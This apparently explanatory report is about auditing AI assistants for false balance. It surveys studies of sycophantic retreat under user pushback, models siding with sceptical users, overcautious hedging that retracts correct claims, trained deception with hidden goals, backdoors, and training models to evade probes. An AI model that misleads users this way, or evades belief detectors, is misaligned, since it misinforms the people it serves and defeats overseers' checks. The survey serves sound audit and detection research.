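An assistant can hedge on a settled question without being told to. If a supplement shop's assistant hedges about vaccines, the customer may have sounded doubtful before asking, or may have disputed a firm first answer until the assistant softened it. The model may also have learned in its general training to be cautious about any claim that someone could challenge. An auditor who cannot edit the shop's system prompt has to infer the cause from the assistant's answers, and has to rule out all of these explanations before blaming the shop.

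### Sceptical users and small models

Minjong Cheon's *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, published in July 2026, tested whether a user's scepticism alone can produce false balance. It asked three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others asserted a common myth that the model should have corrected. The user's tone was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, while the question stayed the same. The concerned tone was a control to check whether models were reacting to any show of feeling rather than to scepticism. Cheon reports 135,000 single-turn answers, but the paper's breakdown of the conditions implies 202,500.

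A judge scored the answers for false balance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed near zero however sceptical the user was. Cheon then measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two sides as equal. This finer measure showed a shift away from false balance. Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its hedging and false-balance phrases did not reliably increase. Qwen's rate of consensus phrases rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. Concern had almost no effect on any of the three models.

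Phrase counts can be misleading, so Cheon also had an independent judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question. The judge chose the answer to the sceptical user as the more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. This supports the direction of the shift but suggests that the shift was often too small to notice.

If a model argues harder with sceptics, an auditor who poses as a sceptical customer may get unusually firm answers, which could hide the effect of an instruction to present both sides.

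The results also depended on the subject. Under strong scepticism, Llama's rate of consensus phrases rose by 0.133 when it corrected climate myths but fell by 0.050 when it corrected vaccine myths. Qwen reacted almost equally on climate and vaccine facts, so the topic of vaccines doesn't cause this reversal in every model.

In a further test on climate change, the user's scepticism built up over five turns and ended in open conspiracy theory. Llama's average assertiveness score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score on established facts fell by 0.38 and its score on correcting myths rose by 0.50. Qwen's overall score fell by 0.22, while Mistral's rose by 0.17. Each condition had few items, so these figures are better evidence that long conversations differ from short ones than of the size of the difference.

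### Whether the model noticed the scepticism

A model may hold its position because it detects the user's scepticism and resists it, or because it doesn't detect the scepticism. Cheon tried to tell these apart with linear probes, which are simple programs that learn to predict whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical from the numbers a model computes internally. Each probe uses the numbers from one layer, or stage of processing.

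At the best layer, the probes were right 100% of the time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% for Mistral. A program that can find more complicated patterns did worse on Mistral, at 46%. Cheon concludes that Mistral mostly doesn't represent the user's scepticism and is therefore robust only by accident.

That conclusion may be right, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. A score of 72% is better than chance, so Mistral represents some of the difference. The paper's error margins imply only about 50 test examples per model, and a flexible program can easily fail with so few. The perfect scores may also exaggerate what Llama and Qwen recognise, because a strongly sceptical prompt contains different words from a neutral one, and a probe could succeed just by detecting those words.

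Cheon also copied Llama's internal state from a neutral prompt into the model while it processed a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour for half the items, but the effect was not statistically significant. The practical warning does not depend on the probes, because Mistral did not react to a single sceptical remark but did react after five turns.

### Users who reveal their views

Newer systems gave more varied results. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026), Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six of these systems on climate change and four other topics. A scripted user spent seven turns revealing a randomly assigned view, asked the test question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer, but never asked the system to agree. The views on climate change had five levels, from strongly sceptical of the science to strongly accepting.

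Two models judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. On climate change, a 10 was the position that warming is human-caused and serious. An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. On a settled question, such an answer is often false balance, so Timoneda's refusal rates matter here as much as the scores.

In the table, "no stated view" is the average score of the first answer to a user who had revealed no view. "Change per step" is how much the score rose with each of the four steps in the user's view from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting, so a system whose answers don't depend on the user's views has a change of zero. The vaccine test used the same method and a similar scale, but only one judge, GPT-5.5.

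| System | Climate: no stated view | Climate: change per step | Climate: refused | Vaccines: no stated view | Vaccines: change per step | Vaccines: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0% | 9.80 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 0.02 | 0% | 8.44 | 0.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 0.03 | 0% | 10.00 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0% | 9.62 | 0.05 | 0% |
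| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 0.20 | 16% | 10.00 | 0.61 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 0.56 | 0% | 6.98 | 0.70 | 0% |

Grok answered all users but gave sceptics different answers. Its climate answers to strongly sceptical users averaged 6.78. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down its severity. The scale combines a settled question about the cause with a partly open judgement about severity, so such answers aren't always factually wrong. But in 22% and 31% of its answers to the two sceptical groups, Grok took the sceptic's side outright. On vaccines, its answers averaged 5.21 for strongly sceptical users and 3.71 for moderately sceptical ones.

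With sceptics, Gemma instead mostly took a position on climate change less often, doing so in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two sceptical groups, compared with at least 96% for everyone else. When it did answer strongly sceptical users, its average score was 9.47, so leaving out refusals would have made it look nearly as firm as the others. Counting each refusal as 5 would lower that average to about 7.5.

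The other four systems did not move towards the user's opinion on climate change, even though every system could place users correctly on a political scale. All six moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that restraint on political topics is a policy rather than a lack of ability, though the experiment cannot show whether developers chose that policy deliberately.

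Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their developer interfaces and ran the other three models locally, so the system prompts of the companies' chat products probably did not affect the results. If the supplement shop's assistant ran on Grok 4.3, a sceptical customer might get a doubtful answer about vaccines even if the shop had written nothing about health. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, had already linked misleading climate answers to the user's apparent views.

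A user's views on one topic can affect answers on another. After the abortion questions, the scripted user asked whether people should have free access to guns. When the user was strongly anti-abortion, 35% of the Grok replies that took a position were a bare "Yes". Grok never gave that answer to users who supported abortion rights. The size of this effect depended heavily on which judge scored the short answers, but it is still another reason to ask each question in a new conversation.

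### When a new release treats users differently

Sycophancy can also change when a developer updates a model. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same script. The comparison covered only abortion, which is largely a question of values, so it measures how the system adapts to users rather than false balance. Scores range from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

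| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average score | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When it took a position, Grok 3 agreed with both strong liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodated conservatives, and answered them more often. If refusals count as 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have shown little change.

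Some of these averages rest on very few answers, including two for Grok 3 with strongly conservative users. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and the February conversations were not part of the preregistered study. The data cannot show whether xAI intended the change. An auditor who happened to use a conservative persona could mistake such an update for a new instruction from the operator.

### Pushback after a correct answer

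UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London tested a more direct kind of pressure and presented their report at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, the researchers disputed correct climate answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and finally offered fabricated evidence.

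Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that all 15 models gave way when users pushed back, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement.

The 80% is a share of the correct answers that models changed, not of all their correct answers. If the researchers challenged 100 correct answers and 33 changed, about 26 would have changed at the first disagreement and seven later. The models would have kept the other 67 despite all the pressure.

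Global Issues gives no results for individual models. All 15 gave way to pushback, but one could have abandoned half its answers and another only one in twenty. To tell whether pushback explains a particular assistant's hedging, an auditor needs to know how often its underlying model gives way.

An assistant can reasonably become slightly less confident when a user disagrees. Suppose it gives a claim a 99% probability, and users dispute true claims of this kind 30% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. Disagreement then halves the odds that the claim is true from 99 to 1 to 49.5 to 1, which lowers the probability to about 98%. Fabricated evidence is harder to handle, since an assistant that cannot check a study has some reason to take it seriously. But one unfamiliar study should not reverse a conclusion that rests on many others.

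Some answers would also change without any pressure. When researchers challenge only correct answers, random variation in a model's replies can only lower its accuracy. An auditor can measure this variation by having a second user ask for the answer again without challenging it. The best models initially got 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions right, which suggests that chance would account for only a small part of the fall in accuracy.

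### Why the three studies disagree

Cheon found that models did not retreat to false balance in single turns, Timoneda found that two of six systems weakened or withheld their climate answers for sceptics, and the UNESCO and UCL researchers found that all 15 models gave way. The studies tested different models. Cheon's three had seven or eight billion parameters and may behave quite differently from the larger systems that people mostly use. Timoneda also found that systems released within months of each other can treat the same user very differently.

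The length of the pressure alone can't explain why the results are so much worse, because most of the answers that changed in the UNESCO experiment did so at the first disagreement. Length may still have some effect, since Llama and Qwen weakened on climate change over five turns in Cheon's study.

The kind of pressure probably matters more. Cheon's single-turn users and Timoneda's users revealed their views before the system answered, whereas the UNESCO researchers contradicted an answer the model had already given. A model trained to admit its mistakes may treat the contradiction as evidence that it was wrong. When Timoneda followed up by asking only for a direct answer, all six systems moved slightly towards the scientific consensus on climate change. Pressing an assistant can therefore make its answer firmer or weaker, depending on what the user says.

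The studies also measured different things. Suppose a model changes its answer from "humans are causing the warming" to "scientists disagree about the cause". Cheon's phrase count would show more false balance, and Timoneda's judges might record a refusal or a lower score. An accuracy test would have to mark the answer right or wrong, and might score it the same as outright denial. The three sets of results are therefore compatible, but nobody can combine them into one rate of sycophancy.

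### Caution without a sceptical user

AI systems sometimes hedge before the user has expressed any view. Grok 4.3's first answers about vaccine safety had an average score of 6.98 when the user had revealed nothing, while four of the other systems scored above 9.6.

A request to check a text can also make a model more cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues studied this in scientific writing in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026). They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. Another model counted "ungrounded" qualifications, meaning doubts or limits that nothing in the original paragraph supported.

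In paragraphs that analyse results, the original authors wrote 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o also wrote 0.04, but GPT-5.5 wrote 0.47 and GPT-6-astra wrote 1.30. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08. Across all types of paragraph, GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. In one case, the paper's measurements confirmed that a journal's summaries used simpler language, but GPT-6-astra wrote that the evidence did not establish this.

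How much the models hedged depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked them only to polish a paragraph, none added more ungrounded qualifications than the originals contained. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6-astra reached about 80% of its peer-review level. Asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect of any single request.

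Much of GPT-6-astra's caution was justified. Two doctoral students examined revisions made with the prompt about reviewers' concerns and compared 58 of the authors' claims with the full papers. GPT-6-astra had changed 48 of them, and both students judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted were warranted. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 that the students checked, mostly from GPT-6-astra, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

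These results come from scientific paragraphs, not answers to the public, and the typical qualification was "these results do not establish this" rather than "experts disagree". They still suggest that an operator could cause hedging by accident. A shop that tells its assistant to make sure all health information is scientifically accurate might get more caveats about vaccines. An auditor who saw only the answers would be wrong to infer that the shop had asked for both sides.

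Training could reinforce unwarranted hedging if developers use AI judges to grade answers. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers' scores for overall quality fell by 0.82 points out of 10. Part of that fall may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers, by contrast, found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain in them. The study did not examine how OpenAI trained the models, so it cannot show that rewards from AI judges caused the hedging.

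### A neutral user, a fixed length and several subjects

An auditor can vary both the user and the instruction to separate their effects. The table gives invented average probabilities for the claim that vaccines do not cause autism.

| User | Without the instruction | With "present both sides" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Sceptical | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Suppose a journalist compares a sceptical customer's conversation, in which the assistant gave 0.60, with a neutral test of the underlying model, which gave 0.96. The instruction accounts for only 20 of the 36 points between them, because the model would have given this customer 0.80 without it. The neutral row gives the cleanest estimate of the instruction's effect, and the sceptical row shows its effect on the customers most likely to be misled. The auditor should also test with a user who strongly accepts the science, since some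 models may agree with everyone.

The conversations must also be equally long. A user with no opinion who asks immediately is a poor comparison for one who has talked about vaccines for seven turns. Grok's first climate answer averaged 9.64 when the user had said nothing beforehand, but its average after the longer conversations was only 8.35, even for users who strongly accepted the science. Timoneda's follow-up questions don't explain the drop, because they raised Grok's scores. Claude's vaccine scores rose instead, from 8.44 with no earlier conversation to at least 9.87 for every group that had stated a view. A better neutral user is therefore an undecided one who also mentions the topic and sends the same number of messages. The auditor should compare answers at the same turn and fix any pushback in advance, because a user who improvises may push harder against one assistant than another.

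Results on one subject may not hold for another. Llama corrected climate myths more firmly for a sceptical user but vaccine myths less firmly, and DeepSeek was steadier on climate change than on vaccines. An auditor who measured a model's sycophancy on climate change and subtracted it from the results on vaccines could therefore attribute too much or too little of the hedging to the operator. The auditor needs neutral and sceptical baselines for vaccines and for each control topic, in the same language as the answers being audited. In the UNESCO and UCL tests, models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so a Swahili-language assistant could do worse than an English baseline without any instruction from its operator.

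## Fine-tuning and evidence from inside the model

Suppose the supplement shop fine-tuned the model on a few thousand conversations that treat vaccine safety as an open debate, rather than putting "present both sides" in its system prompt. An auditor who deletes the system prompt will still read "experts disagree", because the cause is now in the model's weights. Neutral questions, which MASK used to establish a model's beliefs, don't help either, because this model would give its trained answer to those too.

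Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the wording. The model may still represent the vaccine question as settled and have learned only to speak as if it were open. Or it may now represent the question as open, in which case comparing its words with its confidence will reveal nothing. ("Belief" here is shorthand for how a model represents and uses a claim.)

Fine-tuning can change how a model expresses uncertainty with little effect on its underlying answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), researchers trained models to add hedges that match their uncertainty, then sampled 20 answers per question and found that the mix of answers had hardly changed. For OLMo2 13B, one version of the training shifted the mix less than rewording the prompt did. An operator could presumably use the same method to train in hedges that don't match the model's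 uncertainty.

However, the effect can occur without anyone intending it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) links alignment training, which developers use to make models safe and helpful, to summaries that replace a source's "confirmed" with the weaker "claims".

### Comparing versions of a model

The best baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. If the shop started from a public model, an auditor can download the original, ask both versions the same questions, and apply the two-part test to the answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the term "model diffing" for the general question of what a fine-tune changed.

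*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a search that an auditor can use without knowing which topic to ask about. It runs both models over the same text, compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token, and collects the tokens that best reveal the difference. For the shop's model, these might include "controversial" and "debate". The method needs output probabilities but not the models' internals. It identified more than a third of the biases that researchers had trained into test models, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that nobody had altered a model.

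Auditors with the weights can also compare activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in the differences, but that mixing in ordinary text mostly removes them. A shop that trained its assistant on both vaccine conversations and everyday delivery questions might hide the traces unintentionally.

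A fine-tuned model can also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes a particular trigger. If the doubt about vaccines appeared only when the prompt contained the shop's name, the two versions would give matching answers to every question that left the name out.

When the earlier weights aren't available, an auditor can compare successive releases, but a new release may differ in many ways at once, as Grok 4.3 presumably did from Grok 3. The shuffling test that Kröger and Barkett used could flag a change between releases, but they tried it only on system prompts.

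Testing a model in several languages can reveal effects that a test in one language misses. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with three models that others had fine-tuned from it, two for Ukrainian users and one for Russian speakers. They asked the models about ten Russian wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English, and had them divide 100% between two opposing positions. An even split on whether a well-documented atrocity happened is false balance.

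The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. So an auditor can't infer a fine-tuned model's slant from its intended audience.

### Tasks that depend on the answer

A model may have learned only a stock reply to direct questions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested for this in models they had trained to assume that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing it. They asked the models to translate sentences such as "I was very pleased" into French, where the form depends on the speaker's gender. On unfamiliar tasks of this kind, models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. The tasks made the belief relevant but did not strictly require it, so even a model that fully held it would not have reached 100%.

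An auditor could ask the shop's assistant how many extra autism diagnoses would follow from vaccinating a million children. If the answer is none, the training has probably changed how the assistant talks about the controversy but not the beliefs it uses in reasoning. An estimate of several thousand would suggest that those beliefs have changed too.

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Earlier tests may therefore have penalized lie detectors for failing to flag false statements that weren't lies.

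### How a linear probe works

A linear probe tries to read a model's belief from its activations:

1. Collect a few hundred statements whose truth is beyond doubt, half of them true and half false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, a list **h** of several thousand numbers.
3. Find a list of weights **w** and a constant b that make the sum **w**·**h** + b high for true statements and low for false ones. The formula 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b)) turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1.
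4. Check the probe on statements about other subjects.
5. Apply it to the disputed claim.

Suppose a probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones scores "The vaccine does not cause autism" at 0.97 in the original model and 0.96 in the fine-tuned one, but the fine-tuned model tells customers that experts disagree. The fine-tuning then seems to have changed only what the model says. If the score instead fell to 0.5, that might mean either that the model now represents the question as open or that fine-tuning damaged its representation of the fact, because the probe has learned only "true" and "false". Probing some questions that really are open would show whether the model now represents the vaccine claim in a similar way.

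Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to tell whether a model is hiding knowledge or has lost it. The method is based on a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. It uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers honestly, and averages the difference between the model's activations at the correct option and at the wrong ones to get a direction **w**. On a new question, the option whose activations **x** give the highest **x**·**w** is the one the model "recognises" as correct.

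When prompts instructed eight models to hide their knowledge, this method still picked the right option 70–87% of the time, against 25% by chance. After Dingeto applied "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge, to one model, accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. However, fine-tuning that makes a model represent a question as open need not erase any knowledge, so the method might not detect it. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, and its detector for deployed models needs the original weights.

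Trained deception has generally been harder to detect than prompted deception. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read a model's written reasoning. The detectors' median accuracy was 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Telling FIBS* by training larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts. For five of eight models trained to have hidden goals, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 90% or more.

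These probes would still miss much false balance. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed them to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and explicitly excluded misleading statements that are true. "Some experts disagree" may be literally true, in which case even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag it.

### Implanting false beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply training can change what a model believes. They implanted 24 false facts one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried to instil each fact with a persuasive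 system prompt.

They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** does the model use the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Resistance to challenge:** does it keep the fact when told that its training included something false, or when a second model argues against it for four turns?
- **Internal representation:** does a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the fact as true?

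Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models used most of the false facts in other tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often gave them up, while the fine-tuned models kept all except those that contradict basic knowledge. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B mostly kept its false beliefs even when told to think longer and look for contradictions.

An auditor could use the debate test, which needs only a chat window. If the shop's assistant returns to "there is no link" as soon as someone cites the large studies, the doubt is probably shallow. But models also abandon correct answers under pressure, as in the UNESCO experiment, so the auditor should also argue with the original model and test other settled topics.

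The ordinary probe classified most of the false facts as true in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models, although the prompted models abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, searching for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

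A probe that can separate implanted facts from others may be detecting an effect of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief. Those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

These results suggest that doubt about measles vaccines would be harder to implant deeply than doubt about an obscure supplement, because a model's original training data contains so much about vaccines. Customers are also less able to spot a wrong answer about the supplement.

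*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) combined training with prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that the model learned to accept whatever the tag contained. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the model acted as if the tagged fact were true 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. These beliefs held up less well under push-back than those from training on a single fact.

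Sutradhar and Roger decoded the activations in the middle layers and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. The original model's activations indicated that a false fact in the tag was false, but the fine-tuned model's did not. An operator with such a model could change its apparent belief by editing one line, and an auditor who removed that line would see the effect disappear.

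They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, and they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure less trustworthy. Dingeto successfully trained a model to evade the recognition method. An operator who wanted to hide inserted doubt could likewise train a model to evade any published probe.

### Models trained to avoid political facts

Some developers have already trained models to suppress facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies two Chinese Qwen3 models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they still have some of the knowledge. The researchers chose 90 questions that had produced particularly inaccurate answers, so their figures don't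 show how often the models mislead users overall.

Three methods worked best at recovering the facts, though no method eliminated every falsehood. One had the model continue a plain text instead of answering in a chat, another put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question, and the third fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty. Ten ordinary answers per question from the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts on the researchers' list, compared with 73% after the honesty training. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, perhaps because any further training partly undid the censorship.

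The simplest way to detect the falsehoods was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. An auditor could paste "Experts disagree about whether the vaccine causes autism" into the shop's assistant, attribute it to a different chatbot and ask for a fact-check. If the assistant corrects the sentence, the training has changed how it answers customers but probably not the information stored in the model.

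Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probes to the same 90 questions and got an AUROC of at least 98% for all but the smallest of six models. But they used only answers that a judge rated as either thoroughly false or fully truthful. A two-sided answer would probably fall between these extremes, so the probes may not detect false balance as accurately.

### Patching and stated confidence

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by changing the activations:

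1. Run the model on an intact text and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered text that changes the answer.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much of the original answer returns.

The share recovered is (patched − altered)/(intact − altered). If stated confidence is 90 with the intact text, 40 with the altered text and 80 after patching, the patch restored 40/50, or 80%, of the lost confidence.

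*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupted the tokens of Gemma 3 27B's answer, then restored individual positions. Restoring one position recovered the model's stated confidence almost completely, and restoring another recovered it partly. Restoring the position next to the second one had practically no effect. The stated confidence therefore depends on information at particular positions.

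Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, strengthened or weakened parts of a model's activations instead of copying in activations from another run. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The correct answer is that the pencil "is" in the blue box if the text rules out red and white, and that it "might be" there if the text rules out only white.

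The model consistently answered with certainty when it should have, but it also did so in many puzzles that left the answer open. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for features (patterns of activity that tend to correspond to one idea) that were more active in open puzzles and made the model more likely to use words like "might". They then boosted the 20 strongest of these features in the cases where the model had wrongly answered with certainty.

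| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain in open puzzles | Errors corrected by boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Suppressing the same 20 features in correctly hedged answers removed all the hedging, while suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model sounds certain by default, and that a small group of features overrides the default when there is reason for doubt. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also found that similar circuits inflate confidence scores across datasets, and that intervening on them improved calibration.

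If larger models work in a similar way, fine-tuning could add hedges by making a few features more active, without changing what the model has learned about vaccines. An auditor with the weights could suppress those features and see whether a firm answer returns. A percentage is a poor check on the wording, because the features in the table that controlled "might" barely moved the score. Training could therefore change the wording without changing the score.

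The puzzles are very different from the shop's website, though, because their uncertainty is purely logical. The researchers also tested only one small model, with its reasoning switched off. And "experts disagree" is a firm statement about experts, so the features linked to "might" may have little to do with that phrase.

### What the measurements may be picking up

A probe can be accurate without detecting what it was meant to detect. Dingeto reports a probe for two-option questions that was right 98.5% of the time because it read the model's chosen answer and reversed it. *Believe It or Not* reports that one of its stricter probes partly responded to how normal or conventional a statement was. A probe might likewise learn to detect whether most people accept a claim instead of whether it is true. The two nearly coincide for vaccines, but testing the probe on popular misconceptions would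 help to separate them. Yamin and colleagues add that a probe learns from labels that people supply, so its output doesn't come purely from the model.

A model may also have no single stored belief to find. One of Slocum's models had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

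Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probes flagged the denial when the system prompt described a business customer, but rarely when it described a free user, for whom the model behaved normally. The model behind the shop's assistant could also represent the vaccine question as open when playing that role and as settled elsewhere, so an auditor should measure it with the shop's system prompt in place.

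Deliberately training a belief into a model doesn't give researchers a reliable way to know what it believes either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether the training worked requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief.

Most outsiders can't run these measurements, because companies rarely release the weights of the models behind their products. A customer or journalist can still ask indirect questions, switch languages or have the assistant fact-check its own sentence.

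### The missing experiment

No one seems to have fine-tuned a model to produce false balance and then tested whether auditors could detect it. The nearest work is probably *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that made the model continue many varied texts. Tools that read the models' internals helped less.

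Models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents. The shop's assistant would probably be harder to audit for this reason, since a shop would most likely use example conversations.

A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on two-sided conversations about vaccines and another on documents that describe medical researchers as divided. A third copy could be trained to express justified doubt about an open question, as a check for false alarms. Auditors who didn't know which copy was which would then identify what had changed in each and judge whether the evidence supported the change.

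## Deployed assistants and the rules written for them

Researchers in a laboratory know which line they added to a prompt, but people who notice an odd answer from a public chatbot have to work out the cause from the answer, usually without seeing the instructions. People did this much more successfully with Grok in 2025 than with the US government's America.gov chatbot in 2026.

### Grok on climate change

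In May 2025 Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok 3, then the latest chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, it cited US government agencies on the risks and then contrasted their findings with the claims of people who downplay them. When a reporter asked the same question, Grok answered that the threat's "immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". A few days later its answer included the line "Neither 'we're all gonna die' nor 'it's all a hoax' holds up." ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes to the question of whether climate change is an urgent threat.

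Part of Grok's hedging was defensible. How urgent a threat is depends partly on what people value. In another reply, Grok said that the planet will endure and that the most immediate risks are to people and vulnerable species, which many scientists would accept. It also cited Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adapting costs less than drastic emission cuts, which is more about economics and priorities than climate science.

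The line about the hoax is worse. Both halves of it are true, but together they leave the reader somewhere between doom and hoax, with no indication that the evidence is much closer to serious danger. Théo Alves Da Costa, who heads the French nonprofit Data for Good, said Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time, including claims about solar cycles and natural variability. Those claims concern the cause of the warming, which is settled.

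The evidence about why Grok answered this way is weak. When the reporter asked, Grok answered that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views. But a chatbot has no dependable record of its own training, and Grok may have been repeating what people had written about it. Musk had a motive, since he had promised to rid Grok of liberal ideas. But Grok also drew on posts from X, Musk's social network, where climate denial is common, so it could have produced these answers without any instruction. Dessler noticed that earlier versions had answered differently, but the training, the prompt and the sources can all change between versions. xAI did not comment.

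These answers are also out of date. In Timoneda's 2026 tests, Grok 4.3 mostly gave the scientific view when users had revealed no opinion.

### The same questions under old prompts

Evidence about Grok's political answers is much stronger, because xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. This allowed the *New York Times* to test Grok with old prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used the developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under successive prompts.

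| Date in 2025 | What happened to the prompt | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI soon disabled it | Repeated the claim in public |
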